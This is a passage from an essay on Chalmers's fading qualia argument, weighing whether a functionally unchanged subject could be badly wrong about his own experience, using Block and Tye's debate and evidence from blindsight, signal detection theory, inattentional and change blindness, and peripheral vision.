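We might call a person rational because her beliefs and inferences fit together, or because she is reliable about some subject, such as her own experience. Joe is coherent but unreliable about his experience, just as the woman in the vat is coherent but unreliable about her surroundings. Chalmers points to Joe's sensible conversation and sound inferences, which are evidence of coherence.

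If being rational includes being reliable about one's experience, then a rational being can't be massively mistaken about it, but Joe isn't rational in that sense, so the claim doesn't rule him out. If being rational requires only coherence, Joe is rational, but then it is far from obvious that rational beings can't make his mistake. Block makes a similar distinction. He says the mechanisms of rationality are mainly those of reasoning, evaluating, thinking and deciding, and they could all work properly in someone whose thinking was cut off from his experience.

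The vat is not a perfect comparison. The woman has misleading evidence about the park and no better evidence to correct it. Joe, however, might seem to believe something that conflicts with excellent evidence, namely his pale experience, which looks more like irrationality than bad luck.

An identity theorist can reply by distinguishing experience from access. Joe can use exactly the same information in his reasoning as Dave can, and none of it indicates that his experience is pale. If only accessible evidence can make a belief irrational, Joe's mistaken belief is not irrational. Some philosophers will insist that just having an experience gives a person reason to believe that she has it, even if she can't use that reason. On their view Joe is irrational, so he is not a fully rational being who is massively mistaken.

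Michael Tye defends his own version of the argument in *Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips*, a chapter of *Blockheads!* (2019), a collection of essays about Block's work. According to Block, Tye thinks experience would survive the surgery because the system's evolutionary history stays the same. Tye finds it "difficult to swallow" that a fully rational being could be radically mistaken about his phenomenal life. He says this about Robot, whose error Chalmers finds easier to accept than Joe's.

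Block replied to Tye in the same volume and adapted the reply for his 2023 book. He complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, counting ten uses of the word and its variants. He thinks Tye's argument has all the weaknesses of Chalmers's and one more, because Chalmers at least appeals to an observed regularity. The accusation of assuming functionalism fits Tye less well, since he doesn't rest his case on organization. But the complaint about plausibility is fair, and an intuition about "fully rational" beings is weak evidence until we know which sense of "rational" Tye means.

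Block also reports a point by the philosopher Adam Pautz. Chalmers thinks that fading qualia are logically possible, so if they can't occur in our world, that fact might have been otherwise. We would expect to learn such a fact from observation, and it would be very strange if reasoning alone could establish it. Block thinks this point counts more against Tye than against Chalmers.

### Whether Joe's judgments are false

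Some of Joe's judgments may be true, though both sides have so far assumed that he is wrong. Chalmers uses "red experience" as shorthand for the kind of color experience he usually has when he looks at red things. If Joe uses the phrase in the same way for his own experiences, and red things now usually look pale pink to him, then he is right when he says that the uniforms look red. Chalmers accepts something similar about people with inverted qualia, who might experience red things as other people experience blue ones. He says they would not be systematically wrong about their experiences, since the differences and intensities they report may well be real. Joe is worse off, because he reports differences and intensities that his experience has lost.

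Some of Joe's judgments can be true in another way. Suppose you write a note by hand that says, "My handwriting looks like this." The note contains what it describes, so it can't be wrong. If your hand becomes shaky and you write the sentence again, the new note looks different but is also true. If you add that your handwriting is as steady as ever, that part is false.

Some philosophers think introspective judgments can work the same way. Schwitzgebel describes views on which a properly formed introspective judgment, such as "I'm experiencing *this*," contains the experience it is about. Chalmers himself defended a view of this sort in his 2003 work on phenomenal belief. If it is correct, Joe's judgment contains a pale pink experience and Dave's contains a bright red one, so they make different judgments in the same words and both are right. Joe is therefore not wrong about everything he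 experiences, even though his functional organization hasn't changed.

This makes acceptance somewhat easier, and it makes the accuracy premise less useful to Chalmers. One attractive explanation of why people judge their own experience so well is that the judgment contains the experience. But that would be as true of Joe as of Dave, so it doesn't rule out someone like Joe. To exclude him, Chalmers has to rely on judgments that the experience doesn't make true, such as that two shades look different or that the colors are as vivid as they were yesterday. These judgments are like the remark about steady handwriting.

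The identity theorist also has to give up the claim that function alone fixes everything a subject judges, which Chalmers used to argue, against Searle, that Joe's mind had no room for new beliefs. Joe's beliefs can then differ from Dave's while their organization stays the same, but this does little to support the possibility of Searle's trapped subject. Joe's judgment contains a different experience, but it has the same effects as Dave's, so it doesn't lead to amazement, a wish to cry out, or the thought that he is going blind.

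Tye uses the difference in concepts as an argument against fading. He supposes that your word "pain" expresses a concept that picks out a state by its essence, which is how it feels, much as "water" picks out H2O and not just anything that resembles water. If experience is gone after the surgery, the word must pick out a state with no feeling. You would then have acquired a new concept, in a way quite unlike any other case of acquiring one. Tye concludes that the most reasonable view is that the concept, the beliefs and the experience all stay the same.

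Block accepts that the concepts differ and doesn't find this puzzling. On his view, a concept of an experience includes something like a sample of it. If Joe's experiences differ from Dave's, his samples differ too, and Robot's samples aren't of any experience. No other new concept arises this way, but Block doesn't count that against the idea, since no other case involves replacing someone's brain with chips. His account explains why the concepts would change if experience did. It doesn't show that experience would change, so neither Tye's argument nor Block's reply settles that question.

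If a concept of an experience includes a sample, even some of Joe's claims about intensity could be true. If all his experiences have faded in proportion, his worst headaches are still his worst, and when he calls a headache terrible he may mean that it is close to the top of his own range. If he has had the same half-silicon brain since birth, he never had more vivid experiences to misremember.

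Joe's judgments about differences are harder to defend as true. When he sorts paint samples that look identical to him, he will say, sincerely and with full attention, that one looks slightly redder than another. If he judges that *this* shade differs from *that* one, his judgment contains both experiences and is still false.

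## Blindsight

Joe's mistake would be easier to accept if real people made mistakes like it. Blindsight is the best-known condition in which people's reports about their vision seem not to match what it can do. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, but when experimenters press them to guess what is there, they do far better than chance. If their denials are right, people can process some visual information without experiencing it.

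### D.B. and G.Y.

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz named the condition. His first patient, D.B., had a lesion in his right primary visual cortex. Each side of the brain handles the opposite side of the visual field, and D.B. reported seeing nothing in his left half-field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarizes the experiments Weiskrantz and his colleagues published in 1974. They flashed a light in the blind half-field and asked D.B. to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he did much better when he pointed, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

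In forced-choice tasks like the last two, the subject has to pick one of the given answers even if he insists that he is guessing. The philosopher Ian Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that D.B. spoke of a "feeling" that the shape was smooth (the O) or jagged (the X). But D.B. is a difficult case to base a theory on, because metal clips in his brain prevented researchers from mapping his lesion, and he later described afterimages and seems to have recovered some sight.

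Researchers have studied G.Y. far more. When he was eight, a traffic accident caused bleeding that destroyed nearly all of his left primary visual cortex, sparing a small part that serves the center of gaze. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he told a television interviewer, adding that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he judges the direction of a stimulus moving on his blind side almost perfectly.

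In a 1997 experiment, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals and asked G.Y. which one. At two places in his blind field, when he knew where the circle would appear, he was right on 98 and 97 percent of trials but reported awareness on 65 and 62 percent. So on about a third of the trials he answered correctly and reported no awareness.

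G.Y. compared a moving stimulus in his blind field to a black shadow on a black background and, on another occasion, to "a mouse under a blanket." He said he was sometimes aware of motion that had no shape, color or depth.

### Whether the patient is wrong

On the standard reading of blindsight, the patient correctly reports that he has no experience of the stimulus, even though his guesses about it are surprisingly accurate.

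Phillips thinks that patients like G.Y. have severely degraded and unfamiliar visual experience in the blind field, and that they deny it because they are cautious about what they call seeing. If so, they report less experience than they have, whereas Joe reports more than he has. So neither reading gives the identity theorist a patient who makes Joe's mistake.

The best evidence for Phillips's view is that the denials depend on how experimenters ask. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth (2001) showed G.Y. a bright white stimulus at many places in his blind field. When told to press a button if he *saw* something, he almost never pressed it, except for stimuli near the spared center. When told to press it if he was *aware* of something, he pressed it for stimuli across large parts of the field, although the stimuli were the same.

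Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found something similar in a woman known as G.R. She reported no awareness when she had to answer yes or no. On a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience, she performed better than chance only when she rated her experience as at least weak. Mazzi and colleagues (2016) found that another patient, S.L., gave "guessed" answers on a two-option measure in trials that included some she rated as weak experience on a longer scale. G.Y. once volunteered that his awareness score for some faint stimuli should be minus one or minus two. It is hard to know what he could have meant unless some of what he usually called unawareness was very dim awareness.

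Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, acknowledges that the finer scale may instead have led G.R. to exaggerate how much she experienced, and that the word "aware" may have done the same for G.Y. These would be real over-reports, the only ones anybody has suggested in this literature. But they would be slight, since these patients claimed only to experience something faint, whereas Joe insists that he has the full, vivid experience of an ordinary fan at a basketball game.

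Phillips has to explain why someone who sees would say that he doesn't. Part of his answer is that G.Y. sees very little in his blind field. G.Y. could tell red from blue with 92 percent accuracy, but when he kept his eyes closed until the color was already on the screen, his accuracy fell to 48 percent, which is chance. He seems to have relied on how strongly each stimulus stood out when it appeared, not on its color. Someone who sees colored objects normally in the other half of his visual field might well not call this seeing. Phillips also thinks G.Y.'s motives affect his reports. G.Y. has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and laboratories around the world have flown him in because he is supposed to respond without awareness.

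If that is why G.Y. says no, he may not be wrong about his experience. He may correctly believe that something faint is going on but that it falls short of what the experimenter means by "seeing." Phillips says that if "something" means an object, G.Y. is right that he doesn't see anything. G.Y. would be a precedent for mistaken introspection only if he judged that he has no experience, rather than just declining to report it. Even then, his mistake would be in the opposite direction from Joe's.

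### How a cautious observer can seem blind

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, shows how caution alone could produce much of this pattern. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal response, a single number for the strength of the sensory evidence. This number varies from trial to trial, even when the screen is blank, because the eye and brain are noisy. In the simplest version, responses to blanks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and responses to stimuli follow the same distribution shifted upward.

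The size of the shift is the observer's sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime." If $d'$ is 0, stimuli and blanks produce the same responses and nobody could tell them apart. The observer also has a criterion, $k$, and says "yes" only when the response exceeds it. If $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{stimulus}) = 1 - \Phi(k - d'), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{blank}) = 1 - \Phi(k).$$

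Suppose that $d' = 1$ and $k = 2.65$, so the observer says "yes" only when the response is at least 2.65 standard deviations above the average for a blank. He then says "yes" to $1 - \Phi(1.65)$, or about 5 percent, of the stimuli, and to $1 - \Phi(2.65)$, or about 0.4 percent, of the blanks. If half the trials are blanks, he is right about 52 percent of the time, so he looks blind.

Now the experimenter presents a stimulus in one of two intervals and makes him choose. He no longer needs a criterion, because he can pick whichever interval produced the stronger response. The difference between the two responses has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

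$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76.$$

The man who said "no" to 95 percent of the stimuli now picks the right interval about 76 percent of the time, though his sensitivity hasn't changed.

Researchers often measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions and call it $c$, so that $c = k - d'/2$. In the example, $c$ is 2.15. When Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) tested G.Y., his criterion averaged 1.87 in yes-or-no tasks and 0.01 in forced choice, where 0 is neutral. The table shows how his degree of caution would affect an observer whose $d'$ is 1.

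| Observer with $d' = 1$ | $k$ | Says "yes" to stimuli | Says "yes" to blanks | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| As cautious as G.Y. | 2.37 | 9% | 0.9% | 76% |
| The worked example | 2.65 | 5% | 0.4% | 76% |

A person can deny nearly every stimulus and still use the same sensory evidence to choose well. This doesn't show that he experiences the stimuli, because the calculation doesn't involve experience. Phillips's 2016 paper gives an example in which the caution comes from the payoffs. If an experimenter paid you a dollar for each correct "yes" and fined you a hundred dollars for each wrong one, you would hardly ever say "yes," but few people would think the fines had dimmed your experience.

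The simple model fits some of G.Y.'s results better than others. With moving stimuli, Azzopardi and Cowey found the same underlying sensitivity in both kinds of task, as the model predicts. With stationary gratings, they found that he was more sensitive in forced choice than in the yes-or-no task, even after they allowed for his criterion. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports the same gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The gap did not appear when the monkeys saw faint stimuli on the unaffected side, so weak vision alone doesn't explain it.

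Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that the criterion might vary from trial to trial. If it varied with a standard deviation of 1, an observer with a true $d'$ of 1 would appear to have a $d'$ of about 0.71 in the yes-or-no task but would do as well as before in the forced-choice task. Phillips accepts this and argues that G.Y.'s criterion varies because people steady their criteria by drawing on past experience of similar stimuli, and G.Y. makes almost no everyday use of his blind field.

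### Michel and Lau's reply

The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau think this leaves the most important cases unexplained. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, they grant that patients have some awareness of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. But they think that with faint, stationary or slow-moving stimuli, awareness falls well below what the patient's performance would lead us to expect.

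Their main example is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli in G.Y.'s good field until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials in the good field and 3 percent in the blind one. Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't mean equal vision. A color-blind driver and a driver with normal vision can both tell that a traffic light means stop, one from its position and the other from its color, though the light looks different to them. So G.Y. might apply a stricter standard before reporting awareness of the more unusual experiences in his blind field.

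But G.Y. also had to bet on his answers, and he was as willing to bet high in the blind field as in the good one. Michel and Lau think this rules out boredom or general caution. His high bets matched his correct answers less closely in the blind field, so he seems to have known he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were correct. Michel and Lau doubt that unfamiliarity explains this, since he had lived with the condition for decades and taken part in many similar studies.

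They also argue that vague awareness is the wrong kind to explain G.Y.'s answers. If he feels only that something happened on his right, that feeling can't explain how he knows whether it moved up or down, so the information he uses to answer may still be unconscious. Phillips can reply that different stimuli stand out in different ways, and that a patient can learn to use those differences as clues. This reply works well for red and blue, but it seems less convincing as an account of every task on which G.Y. succeeds.

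The deepest disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks it governs what the patient is willing to say. Michel and Lau think there may also be a criterion within perception, a threshold that sensory activity must pass to produce any experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants probably fire now and then while you read this sentence, but you don't have faint experiences of elephants. If damage to the visual cortex leaves a patient's sensory activity below that threshold, he correctly says "no" because he experiences nothing. Both kinds of criterion can produce the same numbers in a yes-or-no task, so we can't tell from the calculation above which one explains the patient's answers.

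Phillips prefers his own account because it needs only one criterion. Michel and Lau answer with evidence that researchers can shift a criterion by interfering with perception. In one experiment on mice, altering the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex changed how readily the animals responded, with little effect on their sensitivity. This evidence makes a perceptual criterion plausible, but it doesn't show that G.Y. has one that excludes all experience.

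Phillips is probably right about many of the trials that older accounts treated as unconscious, since replacing "see" with "aware" changed so many answers. The matched-performance result is harder for him to explain.

Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) largely favors the degraded-vision account but allows that true blindsight is possible. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026) adopts the standard reading for a mouse model of blindsight, though its title says "putatively" because mice can't report what they see.

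A 2025 study of 39 patients with occipital lobe damage, *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, also suggests that D.B. and G.Y. are not representative of other patients. The patients varied in how much vision they had left, and the extent of damage to the primary visual cortex did not predict how much remained. Damage to MT+, the motion area in Block's example of an identity claim, severely reduced performance on all three of the study's tests. Yet some patients with an intact MT+ had no residual vision, so an intact MT+ is not enough even for performance on the tests.

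### What an identity theorist can take from it

If the standard reading is right for even a few of G.Y.'s trials, accurate performance on a visual task doesn't guarantee visual experience. This helps an identity theorist against anyone who thinks that a system must have experiences because it can sort colors or follow a moving bar. It is less useful to Block than it might seem, because the evidence for missing experience consists largely of patients' denials. Phillips points out that Block takes seriously the idea that some other patients with brain damage experience things they sincerely deny seeing. Block can't then treat a denial as proof that G.Y. experiences nothing.

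Performance and experience may also separate only to a limited extent. Michel and Lau have argued that blindsight shows experience to be distinct from the strength of the visual signal, so researchers can hold one fixed while studying the other. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, thinks this is too simple. Height can change while bone length stays the same, since people are a centimeter or two taller in the morning than at night, but tall people still mostly have long bones. Likewise, an occasional gap between experience and performance would not show that one could disappear while the other stayed exactly the same.

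Chalmers can accept the standard reading as well. His principle is that functional isomorphs have the same experiences, and G.Y. is far from being an isomorph of a sighted person. In the blind field, his sensitivity to contrast is about a hundred times lower than normal. D.B. could tell an X from an O, but he couldn't tell apart figures whose lines ran in the same directions, or a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

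Patients also make little use of what they can detect. Persaud and Cowey (2008) showed G.Y. a grating in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to choose the part without it. At high contrast he still chose the part with the grating 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when they had asked him to find it (64 percent). In his good field he followed both instructions better as the contrast rose. Phillips suggests that G.Y. kept choosing the stronger signal unless he was sure that he saw something, which he rarely was. Even if Phillips is right, a sighted person would have used the information in a way that G.Y. did not.

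Outside the laboratory, patients rarely act on the blind field without prompting. T.N., a man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides, may be an exception, since he walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it. Phillips argues that the lack of spontaneous action shows only caution, because someone who doesn't think there is a glass in front of him won't reach for it, whatever he dimly experiences. He may be right, but then function and experience have declined together, as they do in Chalmers's examples of fading, so blindsight is no precedent for Joe.

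In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), Block imagined a patient closer to Joe. This patient has blindsight but learns to prompt himself to guess, without waiting for an experimenter, until the answers simply come to him. He knows that there is an X on his left, and he can reason about it and act on it, but he has no visual experience of it and says so. Block called this superblindsight and didn't claim that anyone has it.

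A few real cases come close to fading qualia. Nicholas Humphrey's *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) describes Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. At first she seemed completely blind. After a few hours of play with Humphrey she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. Nobody knows what, if anything, she experienced. Block's *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996) cites a man who could read single words and recognize faces in the part of his visual field served by a small surviving island of visual cortex. He regarded himself as blind, denied seeing the words, and explained that "it clicks." Block thought this might be access without experience, at least in a limited form.

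Daniel Dennett, quoted in Phillips (2016), doubts that even superblindsight would show this. A patient who complained that he had no visual experience might only be misdescribing how little information his vision now gave him. We could answer Dennett by imagining a patient who gets more and more information from his blind field, until he can describe a crowd as well as anyone. As long as he truthfully adds that he sees none of it, he still differs from a sighted person in what he says and believes about himself, so he is not a functional isomorph of one. To turn him into Joe, we would have to make him sincerely insist that the crowd looks as vivid as ever, which would remove the denial that gave us reason to think his experience was missing.

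## Inattentional blindness and change blindness

People with healthy brains also fail to report things in plain view. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change from one view to the next. Because the people in these experiments have an undamaged visual cortex, their mistakes might seem closer to Joe's than G.Y.'s are.

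### The cross and the gorilla

The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock studied inattentional blindness by showing observers a large cross for a fraction of a second and asking which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected object appears with the cross, and the experimenter then asks whether observers saw anything else. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a version in which the object was a small black square and about 25 percent of observers missed it. Observers then do one trial knowing that something extra might appear, and another in which they ignore the cross and look only for the object. Most now report it, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the earlier misses.

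*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports that the share of observers who missed an unexpected object rose to about 75 percent when Mack and Rock moved the cross to one side and put the object where observers were looking. Observers usually noticed their own name, but they tended to miss it when one letter was wrong. The visual system must therefore process an unattended word in some detail before observers notice it, which leaves open whether they experience the words they never report.

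Simons and Chabris used a longer and stranger event. In their 75-second videos, three players in white and three in black moved around while each team passed its own basketball. Observers counted one team's passes, and some counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. After about 45 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. In half of the videos the players and the woman looked partly transparent, as in earlier experiments by Ulric Neisser, and in the other half they looked normal.

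Of the 192 observers, 46 percent failed to notice the woman. The transparent videos raised that figure, but a third of the observers missed her in the normal videos too. People noticed the black gorilla more often when counting the black team's passes (58 percent) than when counting the white team's (27 percent). In another version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of the twelve viewers still missed it.

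Simons and Chabris asked each observer a series of questions, ending with whether a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, had walked across the screen. None of the 88 people who had missed the event remembered it when asked this last question. Several didn't believe it had happened until they watched the video again.

### Whether "I saw nothing" is true

Someone who says she saw no gorilla may be right about her experience. If her attention was on the ball and she didn't experience the gorilla, she is mistaken only about what was in the video. She may instead have experienced it and forgotten it before anyone asked, or experienced it too faintly to think it worth mentioning. In either case she reports less experience than she had, as G.Y. does if Phillips is right.

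The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe proposed the forgetting account, which he calls inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris think it is less likely than blindness. They cite an experiment by Becklen and Cervone (1983) with one of Neisser's umbrella videos. About a third of observers noticed the woman, whether the video continued after she left or stopped at once. When it stopped with her halfway across the screen, still in view, only 7 percent reported her. Simons and Chabris also point out that observers were astonished to see the gorilla on the replay, which they would not expect if the observers had seen it the first time. This argument seems weaker, because anyone who had completely forgotten a gorilla would be astonished too. They concede that experiments may be unable to settle the matter, since a defender of forgetting can always say that the question came too late.

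It is easier to find out whether people who deny seeing an object have any information about it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on this question with more than 25,000 people. Phillips, who explains blindsight as cautious reporting, was a coauthor. In the first experiment, 374 people did the cross task, and a vertical red line appeared near one edge of the display on the fourth trial. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 107 said no. These 107 were then told that there had been a line and asked to guess which side it was on, and 64 percent chose correctly.

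In the later experiments, people answered questions about color and shape. In two of them, an object moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some squares bounced off the walls. The table gives the sensitivity, $d'$, of people who had denied noticing anything. Its last column converts $d'$ into the share of correct answers an unbiased observer would give, where 50 percent is chance.

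| Experiment | People who said "no" | Question | $d'$ | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief line | 107 | Side | 0.51 | 64% |
| 2. Brief line | 234 | Color | 0.38 | 58% |
| 3. Brief line, "highly confident" group only | 204 | Side | 0.34 | 59% |
| 4. Moving black or white shape | 417 | Color | 0.82 | 66% |
| | | Shape | 0.21 | 54% |
| | | Side | 0.07 | 52% |
| 5. Moving orange or green shape | 2,339 | Color | 0.12 | 52% |
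| | | Shape | 0.23 | 55% |
| | | Side | 0.03 | 51% |

The two results for which side a moving shape was on are no better than chance. The color result in the fourth experiment is probably too high. People following the white squares were much more likely to notice a white shape than a black one, so those who noticed nothing had reason to guess that it was black. The fifth experiment removed that clue, and sensitivity to color fell to one seventh of its earlier value but stayed above chance.

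Each person went through only one critical trial, so these results describe groups, not individuals. We would expect 64 percent correct answers if 27 percent of the 107 people knew which side the line was on and the others guessed, or if all 107 had the same faint evidence. The third experiment tested whether only hesitant people had the information. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, but the 601 people who were one step less confident did not. The data therefore don't show a simple relation between confidence and information among people who said they had noticed nothing.

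The experimenters also asked people who were shown no extra object whether they had noticed anything. In the fifth experiment, 71 percent of the people shown an object said they had noticed something, and so did 7 percent of the people shown none. This gives a criterion, $c$, of 0.45, so people were somewhat reluctant to say yes, though far less so than G.Y. was.

Nartker and colleagues think inattention probably weakens awareness without abolishing it, and that people then under-report what is left. They call this interpretation tentative and accept that the correct guesses might come from unconscious information, as in the standard interpretation of blindsight. They also allow that people may have forgotten some of what they saw, though not all of it if they could still pick the right color. Whether the people who said no had a faint experience or none, they did not overstate what they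 experienced.

Only the 7 percent who claimed to notice something when nothing was there may have over-reported. Some of them may have noticed something else, such as a flicker on their own screen. Even if all of them were wrong, their mistake about whether something unusual had happened on the last trial is much narrower than Joe's mistake about how the whole basketball game looks and sounds to him.

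### The stranger behind the door

Inattentional blindness is not much use against Chalmers because his charge concerns attentive subjects. Change blindness is more promising, since people can miss a change to something they are attending to. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tested this on a university campus in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998). An experimenter with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 or 15 seconds, two men carrying a door walked between them. The experimenter took the back of the door and left with it, while the man who had been carrying that end stayed behind, took out an identical map and kept asking for directions. The two experimenters wore different clothes, differed in height by about five centimeters and had clearly different voices.

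Seven of the 15 pedestrians said they had noticed the change. All seven were students of about the experimenters' age, and the eight who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look less closely at the individual features of someone from another social group. They repeated the experiment with the experimenters dressed as construction workers, and only 4 of 12 students noticed. One student who missed the change explained that she had seen the experimenter only as a construction worker.

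A pedestrian who misses the change falsely believes he is still talking to the same man, but he need not be wrong about his present experience. If someone had asked him what color shirt he was now looking at, he could presumably have said. He does not judge that his experience has changed, but this is a mistake about his experience only if his experience of the first man was detailed enough to differ from his experience of the second. The student who saw "a construction worker" may have had much the same experience of both men, if she never experienced their particular features.

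Three other students said at first that they had noticed nothing unusual, but claimed to have noticed the switch when the experimenter asked directly. None could describe a difference between the two men. Simons and Levin suspect that these students were only going along with the question, so they probably weren't mistaken about what they had experienced.

Observers can also miss a large change even with no interruption, if it happens gradually enough that nothing about it draws their attention. Gradual-change experiments are the closest of these in form to the replacement series. But anyone who compared the first picture with the last would see the difference, whereas Joe would compare his first day with chips to his last and report no difference.

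### What people expect to notice

People clearly overestimate how many changes they would notice. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) report in *Change blindness blindness* that Levin and colleagues (2000) described changes from earlier experiments and asked people to predict how well they would do. People predicted 83 percent accuracy on changes that only 11 percent of the original participants had detected. In a later survey, some respondents said such changes would "just pop out."

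Beck and colleagues tested what people misunderstand about noticing changes. They showed pictures of ordinary rooms containing between 4 and 11 objects. After two seconds the screen went blank for a fifth of a second, and the picture came back with one object replaced by another, such as a clock by a wall hanging. Some participants knew they were looking for a change, while others had only been searching the picture for eyeglasses. The first group did better at detecting the change, especially in crowded scenes. People who only predicted their performance expected no such difference, although their predictions became less inaccurate when the experimenters emphasized the contrast between the two tasks.

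These people are wrong about their ability to detect changes, and someone could be wrong about that while being right about how things look to her now. Much of the mistake probably concerns memory. In the study by Levin and colleagues, people were just as overconfident when they imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. Comparing scenes an hour apart depends on remembering the first one, however vivid it was. People may also overestimate how much detail they experience at a single moment, which would be closer to Joe's mistake, but change detection tests this poorly because it always involves memory.

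Learning about one failure to notice something doesn't teach people to expect others. In *But Did You See the Gorilla*, Simons reports that in 2010 he made a sequel to the famous video for people who already knew the trick. They saw the gorilla, but were so intent on watching for it that they missed other unexpected events.

The people in these surveys found it incredible that anyone could fail to notice a new conversation partner. Their overconfidence gives us a reason to distrust our own confidence that no one could lose so much experience without noticing. But Chalmers grants that Joe would notice nothing, and relies instead on the accuracy premise, which is a claim about attentive people describing what is in front of them. The surveys give us less reason to distrust that claim, because people seem to do this task well.

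### Schwitzgebel's comparison and a reader's objection

In 2010 Schwitzgebel used change blindness against Chalmers. He was responding to a variant of the argument in which someone switches a subject back and forth between neurons and chips, but the comparison also applies to Joe. If experience is fairly rich, people in change-blindness experiments miss substantial changes in their own experience. Schwitzgebel grants that their errors are less severe than the ones Chalmers describes, and he accepts Chalmers's point that many of them happen only when people aren't attending to the thing that changes. But the pedestrians seemed to be attending to the man they were talking to. Schwitzgebel thinks such cases should make us less sure that it is absurd to miss a radical change in experience, especially in a very strange situation.

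How much the pedestrians help him depends on what they were attending to. Simons and Levin acknowledge that the pedestrians may have been concentrating on the map, though they often made eye contact. A person can also attend to a man without attending to his shirt or his height, and Simons and Levin conclude that noticing a change probably requires effort to encode the features that will differ. Joe satisfies Chalmers's condition much more strictly. He can concentrate on the red of one uniform for as long as he likes, with no other task or interruption, and still judge that it is vivid.

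A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog raised a different objection. What people miss in a change-blindness experiment is still available in principle to reasoning and report, so they could have noticed it, whereas Joe could not access what he has lost by any means. The reader claimed only that Joe's case is absurd in the weaker sense that Chalmers's argument needs, not that it is a contradiction.

One experiment that Simons and Chabris describe illustrates what the reader had in mind. A woman in athletic clothes, carrying a basketball, asked passers-by for directions to a gym, and while they talked a crowd of confederates walked between them and took the ball. Only a minority mentioned the ball when the experimenters asked whether anything had changed. When asked specifically about a basketball, most of the others remembered it and could describe its unusual coloring. They had the information and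 needed only the right question to report it, but no question would lead Joe to report that his experience has faded.

The difference could still be one of degree, since some ordinary misses are much harder to correct than others. A replay shows an observer who missed the gorilla that it crossed the screen, but not whether she had a faint experience of it the first time. If Wolfe is right that people sometimes experience such things and forget them immediately, even asking her right away would not reveal the mistake. So an ordinary person may well be wrong about a past experience and have no way of finding out, and in that respect Joe is less unusual than he seems.

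Joe's case also differs from these in kind. An observer who misses the gorilla processes the video differently from one who notices it, and afterward the two believe and say different things. Inattention or a failure of memory explains the first observer's error. Joe processes the game exactly as Dave does, and Dave is right about his experience, so Joe's error has no functional explanation. Even much more stubborn cases of inattention and forgetting would differ from Joe's in this way.

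Schwitzgebel replied to the reader that he saw no reason to think it implausible that some changes in experience are impossible to access. He said that Chalmers's case, like the brain in a vat, is set up to hide a change that we would ordinarily detect.

This answers the reader's objection directly, because an identity theorist denies something close to the claim that we could in principle access any change in our experience. But the answer relies entirely on how the case is set up, so it gets no support from experiments in which people miss a gorilla or a change of conversation partner.

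## Overestimated color and detail in peripheral vision

Joe claims more experience than he has, whereas the people who missed the gorilla or the change of conversation partner probably did not. The closest match to his mistake among healthy people may be what most of us believe about our peripheral vision. A spectator watching one player at a basketball game will usually say that the whole arena looks colorful and fairly detailed, including the parts she isn't looking at.

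*Resolution limit of the eye* reports that 10 degrees from the center of gaze, or about ten centimeters to the side at arm's length, resolution is 2.3 times lower than at the center for black-and-white patterns and 4.9 times lower for red-green patterns. *Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) mentions that people cannot identify a playing card in their peripheral vision. If peripheral experience is as poor as this performance, most healthy people have been describing it wrongly all their lives.

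### Draining the color from a scene

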